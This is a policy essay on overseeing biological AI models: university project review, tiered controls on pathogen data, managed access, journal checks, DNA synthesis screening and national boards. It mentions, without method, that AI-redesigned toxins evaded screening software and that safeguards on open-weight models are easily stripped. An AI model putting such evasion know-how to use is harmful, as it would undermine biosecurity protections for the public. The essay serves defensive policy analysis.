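Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies, monitor their use, ban a suspicious user or repair a weak safeguard. RAND tested several open-weight models and found their safeguards unreliable. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a few closed models, but pointed out that these guardrails offer little practical security if equally capable open models answer the same questions.

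Freely downloadable models weaken the case for relying on company safeguards at least as much as the case for review committees. If Anthropic bans a scientist, the scientist can run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company can see what they ask.

Annual checks and conditions on users don't work once a model is on thousands of private machines, so a review committee has to rely on its decision before release. That decision should cover the code and training data as well as the weights, because other people can often use the code and data to rebuild the model. Of the 1,196 biological AI models in Epoch AI's database, about 23% have open weights. Developers have published the code for running 58% of the models and shared the training data for 46%. Under 4% are available only through an interface the developer controls.

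Many developers also build on other people's models. Epoch AI counted 253 models made by fine-tuning an existing one, including 58 based on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. A university committee cannot take back ESM-2, but it can still ask what a team plans to add to it. The addition may be what makes the model dangerous, as when researchers restored some of the viral knowledge that Evo 2's developers had left out.

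### How much of the field do universities build?

Universities produce the vast majority of publicly described biological AI models, according to Epoch AI. Of the models in its database, which covers releases since September 2024, only 3.2% have a documented safeguard against misuse. Safeguards are documented for 95% of the leading general-purpose language models but only 1.4% of the biology-specific models, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

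These percentages show that companies' frameworks barely cover specialised biology, where a campus committee would have the most to do. But they do not mean that 98.6% of biological models are dangerous. Most predict or design proteins and small molecules for ordinary medical research and may need no safeguard. Some developers may also have taken precautions that they did not describe.

Guerra makes a similar point in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Drug and biotechnology companies usually keep their tools and data private for commercial reasons, so she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. Academic tools can also be among the best. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3,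 an open-source protein-design model about ten times faster than its predecessor.

Universities account for a smaller share of the most important models. Epoch AI classed 72 models as notable for reasons such as their citations or the standing of their developers, and companies were far more prominent among these than in the full database. The 72 include general chatbots, which a campus committee would never review. Epoch AI also has little information about models that drug companies keep in-house. Committees confined to universities would therefore cover most biological models but a smaller part of the total danger, and nobody has estimated how much smaller.

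The review workload looks manageable. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Other databases also contain human viruses, so requiring review for models trained on such data would cover more than 38. Even five times as many would be about 190 models worldwide since September 2024, and American universities would have produced only some of them.

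Chatbots and specialised biological models therefore need different reviewers. A university can question its own scientists before they train a virus model, and their grants already give it leverage over them. Only a government can make an AI company submit to a reviewer who can refuse approval.

### Would the work move abroad?

Model training is easier to move abroad than a high-containment laboratory because it requires only data, computing power and a few skilled people. If American review became slow or hostile, some researchers might train models in other countries and publish them for anyone, including Americans, to download.

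If some projects moved abroad, review would do less good, but it could still help. Suppose review halves the danger of every risky project that stays and doesn't change the danger of those that leave. If 20% of the projects leave, the total danger falls by 40% instead of 50%. If moving also doubles a project's danger, perhaps because the new host has weaker security, the total falls by only 20%. With that doubling, review would increase the total danger once more than a third of the projects had left. The country would also lose the researchers and any benefits of their work.

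There is no good evidence on how many teams would move abroad to avoid review. A review lasting a few weeks, like those in Germany or at Stanford, seems unlikely to make a team give up its jobs, students and grants. A ban might, as might a wait of several years like the one some influenza researchers faced. Teams also have fewer places to go than it seems. The United States and China together account for most of the models whose origin Epoch AI could trace, and China's ethics rules are stricter on paper than America's. Under the July policy, an American team cannot take federal life-sciences money to a country of concern.

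International projects are a more immediate problem, because researchers can avoid review without moving abroad. About 29% of the models with known developers involved organisations from more than one country. Such a team could let the partner with the least oversight train and publish the model. An American funder could prevent this by making its grant conditional on review of the whole project, wherever the partners do the computing, but it can't do so for a model built entirely with foreign money.

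## Would controls on data, publication or DNA orders work better?

Controls on data, publication and materials block different steps towards an attack, and some affect people who would never submit a project to a committee. For example, anyone who wants to turn a foreign model's designs into a virus still needs DNA, and a supplier can refuse to sell it.

| Control | Step it blocks | Who bears the burden | Who can avoid it | Does it need a committee? |
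|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project review | Building or releasing a dangerous model | Researchers with hazardous projects | Anyone who need not apply | Yes |
| Data controls | Training a model on dangerous data | Virologists and modellers | Anyone who can manage with older public data | Yes, to classify data and approve some users |
| Managed access | Obtaining a model or a sensitive result | Honest users | Anyone with an open alternative | Usually, to judge users |
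| Journal review | Learning from a published result | Authors and editors | Anyone who publishes elsewhere | Only for rare cases |
| DNA screening | Obtaining the material | Suppliers and their customers | Customers of suppliers that don't screen | No, but someone must investigate suspicious orders |

### Restricting the most dangerous data

Code and computing power are easy to get, but experiments that reveal which changes make a virus more transmissible are expensive and need skilled people. Supporters of data controls therefore favor restricting access to the results, because attackers can't train a model on data they can't obtain.

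In a paper that *Science* published on 6 February 2026, more than 100 researchers argued that governments should limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" and leave most biological data open, according to Newsmax. They pointed out that scientists already accept limits on access to personal data to protect privacy.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, offer a companion framework that sorts data into five levels.

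| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity somebody has accredited |
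| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than natural strains, for viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their code on a secure computer that holds the data, and could take away only results that passed a safety check. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way, but existing environments were not built for training large AI models.

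The evidence is strongest for level 1, which has the lightest controls, because the experiments so far concern plain sequences, which belong in that level. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the protein model ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and experiments with Evo 2 suggest a similar effect. The stricter levels rest on the assumption that a model also needs laboratory measurements, because cells and bodies are too complex to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. That is plausible, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If later models do this well, the tightest controls will protect data that an attacker doesn't need.

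Data controls also come too late for data that is already online. The framework covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped anyone from retraining Evo 2 on published virus sequences. It would slowly become more useful as new experiments produced richer data than what is already public.

The burden would fall mainly on virologists, who would have to classify and protect their data, and on the modellers who want to use it. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that governments could pay for large new collections of biological data while reserving the most sensitive parts for legitimate scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform so that small laboratories can comply. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good. In return, developers might be able to release more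 models openly, because outsiders would find it harder to get the data needed to make them dangerous.

### A committee with a narrower question

Bloomfield and colleagues have little confidence in the way American institutions review research now. They object that:

- IRB members regularly have to weigh the costs and benefits of studies far outside their expertise, and dual-use rules use vague standards such as "reasonably anticipated";
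- NIH writes many of the rules, pays for much of the research and leaves enforcement to the institutions that receive the money;
- researchers find it difficult to appeal against the decisions of many IRBs;
- most of the rules apply only to institutions that take government money.

Their privacy example has some of the same faults. NIH committees control access to human genetic data, and they can take months to decide. Some scientists have complained that the decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. A biosecurity version could easily have the same problems.

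Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that apply to every scientist and depend on facts such as the virus family, the trait under study and the amount of data. It would have to revise the rules often, because AI and data collection are changing quickly.

This plan would keep local review. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and researchers could appeal to an independent body.

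A local committee can probably check whether a dataset fits a written definition more consistently than it can weigh a possible vaccine against the risk of a pandemic, which is also why training data are a good trigger for project review. But the definition determines only how sensitive the data are. At level 3, someone must still approve each use, and a request to train a model that predicts immune evasion raises all the same difficulties as the hypothetical vaccine project.

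### Deciding who may see a result

Microsoft has tried managed access on a finished study. In late 2023, its researchers began a confidential project to test whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. Some of the redesigned proteins got past the software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months working with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others on tests and repairs, and kept the weakness secret until the improved software was in wide use. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

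The researchers still had to decide how much to reveal. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others feared that attackers would learn from it.

The compromise was to publish the paper but hand the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Anyone who wants them must give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and can declassify it if the danger passes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

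This is a good way to handle a result that defenders need and attackers could use. It cannot stop someone from repeating the work independently, so it mostly delays attackers. The delay was useful here because suppliers could fix their software in the meantime, but there might be no such fix for a design for a more transmissible virus.

The IBBIS committee vets prospective readers, and it began work after the experiment was over. It had no say in whether the study should happen or how the team should store the results until then. Microsoft's researchers handled both questions carefully, but a less careful team could have posted everything on the first day. A project committee could require an arrangement like this before the work starts, then let specialists check the users.

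### Journals and preprint servers

Editors see a study when its results are complete, so they can judge the danger better than anyone could from a plan. But they have little control over what happens next. After the bird flu experiments of 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving the details of the mutations out of the papers. Michael Imperiale, a member at the time, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the researchers and NIH did not follow that advice. A World Health Organization panel had supported full publication because of its value to public health.

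The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes scientific journals, responded to that dispute by creating a committee to examine papers that raise dual-use concerns. Imperiale said that the committee had asked for changes to some manuscripts but had never rejected one over biosafety or biosecurity. It may never have received a paper that deserved rejection, or editors may hesitate to suppress finished work, especially when the researchers can submit it elsewhere. The record fits either explanation, so we can't tell from it whether the committee has prevented harm.

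Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, publish faster and check less. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv, two of the largest, screen submissions for dangerous material and pass worrying ones up for closer examination. He said they needed more resources and a process for knowing what to worry about. Dryad, which stores research data from every field, has people check each submission and directs some authors to repositories that restrict access more tightly.

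Developers can bypass all these organisations by posting a model on their own website. Several people at the workshop also noted that researchers in industry have little reason to publish in journals. Checks at publication therefore burden academics most and miss many of the people who build the largest models.

Journals can be more useful in making it easier for researchers to hold back results. Scientists need publications for their careers, so a rule that hides results can deprive them of credit. *Science* accepted Microsoft's paper even though readers must apply to see parts of the evidence, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage such a hazard. If other journals did the same, a review committee could ask for restricted access without asking a young researcher to give up a paper.

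Many workshop participants wanted most checks to happen earlier. One suggestion was for researchers to register computational projects in advance, with a risk assessment even for the safest. Participants had not settled who would run the register. They mentioned an institutional body like those that review laboratory work, or a new external one, and either would amount to project review.

### Screening orders for DNA

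DNA screening can still work after every earlier control has failed. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that stripping the safeguards from capable open-weight models was cheap and easy, but anyone who does this still has to obtain any DNA they need.

A supplier that screens DNA orders compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the current arrangement largely an honour system. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

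The White House tightened the rules on 5 November 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
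- verify its customers;
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

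Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier. The Congressional Research Service adds that the screening policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on people who develop AI models. A university could therefore publish a virus-design model without breaking the policy, even if its own scientists could not easily buy the DNA to test the designs.

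王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but listed further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker might spread purchases over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that older benchtop machines remain in use, that the policy has no force abroad, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering a whole sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. Esvelt also expected much extra work for university biosafety officers, who already help run review committees.

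### Why partial coverage is a problem

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and catch a dangerous one 90% of the time. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA, while one who knew which suppliers did not screen would be almost certain to get it. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and companies to avoid revealing where the weak points are. Mandatory screening would be more dependable than secrecy. If every supplier screened equally well, the chance would fall to 10% for both buyers, and suppliers could report each failed attempt to the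 authorities.

Such a law has unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, asks for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They describe screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that puts most of the work on DNA suppliers, but many suppliers want the law too.

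Congress has two bills before it. The Senate version, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also make the government look for gaps in its biosecurity powers and plan how to fill them, which could reopen discussion of computational research. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next session.

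Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures.

Screening has limits that better coverage would not remove. It looks for sequences already recognised as dangerous, so a truly new design may pass, even though repairs after Microsoft's study made the software harder to fool. It also checks whether the customer is legitimate but doesn't assess the planned experiment, so a respected virologist with a reckless plan would pass the identity check. Finally, screening does not cover toxic chemicals made without DNA.

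### A national board

The most direct alternative to university review is federal review. Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would assign that review to a board within the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2025, but it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

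The July 2026 policy has already ordered a single national panel, the ITPRB, so the bill would add less than it would have in 2025. The bill's main advantage now is permanence, because a later president can rewrite a policy but not a law. It would share the policy's main weakness, that its review depends on federal funding.

The molecular biologist Alina Chan wants a broader, binding standard. In a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, she called for it to be "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" and the agencies that fund it. Much of her evidence concerns accidents. She cited a review that found about 300 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021, probably an undercount because reporting is voluntary. This evidence strongly supports independent oversight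 of laboratories, but it has little bearing on models that exist only on a computer.

The better arguments for judging AI projects centrally are expertise and consistency, which local committees often lack. But a mistake by a national board could affect every institution at once, and a political appointee could use the board to block research for unrelated reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues' combination of central rules, local checks and independent appeals is a reasonable answer to both dangers.

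Local checks could also catch changes that an office in Washington might miss, such as a shift from modelling proteins to modelling viruses under the same grant.

### Where project review would add protection

RAND (2026) compared safeguards across the whole path to an attack and recommends nine. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and their buyers. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The remaining three aim to deter attackers through early warning of outbreaks, quick response and the ability to trace an attack to its source.

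Project review is not on the list. It is also not among the measures that *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) singles out, which include filters on biological design tools, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and rewards for people who find flaws in safeguards.

The omission of committees from RAND's list is a fair warning against treating them as the main defence. But RAND was looking for ways to stop extreme, deliberate attacks. Guerra, who led the work, discussed its focus on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19 in a podcast from RAND (2026). The work did not cover laboratory accidents or whether an honest project is worth its risks. Somebody also has to decide what information to restrict, which is a large part of what a project committee would do.

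How well controls work also depends on the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that controls on materials and information might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-equipped groups may be able to get around them. RAND's strategy relies more on detection and deterrence against those groups. Project review would do almost nothing to stop a state programme directly. It could make a lone attacker's task harder by keeping a powerful model off the internet, but only if no equivalent was available.

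How much project review adds depends on which attempts the other safeguards miss. Suppose DNA screening alone would stop 70 of 100 attempts, and project review alone would stop 20. If the two worked independently, screening would have stopped 14 of those 20 anyway, so review would stop only six more. But if most of the attempts that beat screening used new designs from a model that review could have kept private, screening might miss 15 of the 20. Review would then halve the number that got through, from 30 to 15.

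Project review is therefore most valuable for models that could produce dangerous sequences unlike any that screening software is built to detect. It adds much less for a tool that only helps people reconstruct a well-known virus, because a good supplier should recognise the order. Review also covers some harms that screening does not, such as a careless release by a legitimate laboratory.

Another reason to avoid duplication is that reviewing projects, classifying data, vetting users and investigating DNA orders would all need the same small group of specialists. A university could ask for one application instead of four, and a committee's approval could count towards a request for restricted data or help a DNA supplier confirm that an unusual order was legitimate. The supplier should still check the order, because a committee that approved a plan months earlier cannot know what a researcher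 later decides to buy.

Project review could also start sooner than some of the alternatives, because funding agencies can require it of their grant holders without a new law. RAND warns that several of its safeguards will take years to build and that some will lose their effect if the United States acts alone.
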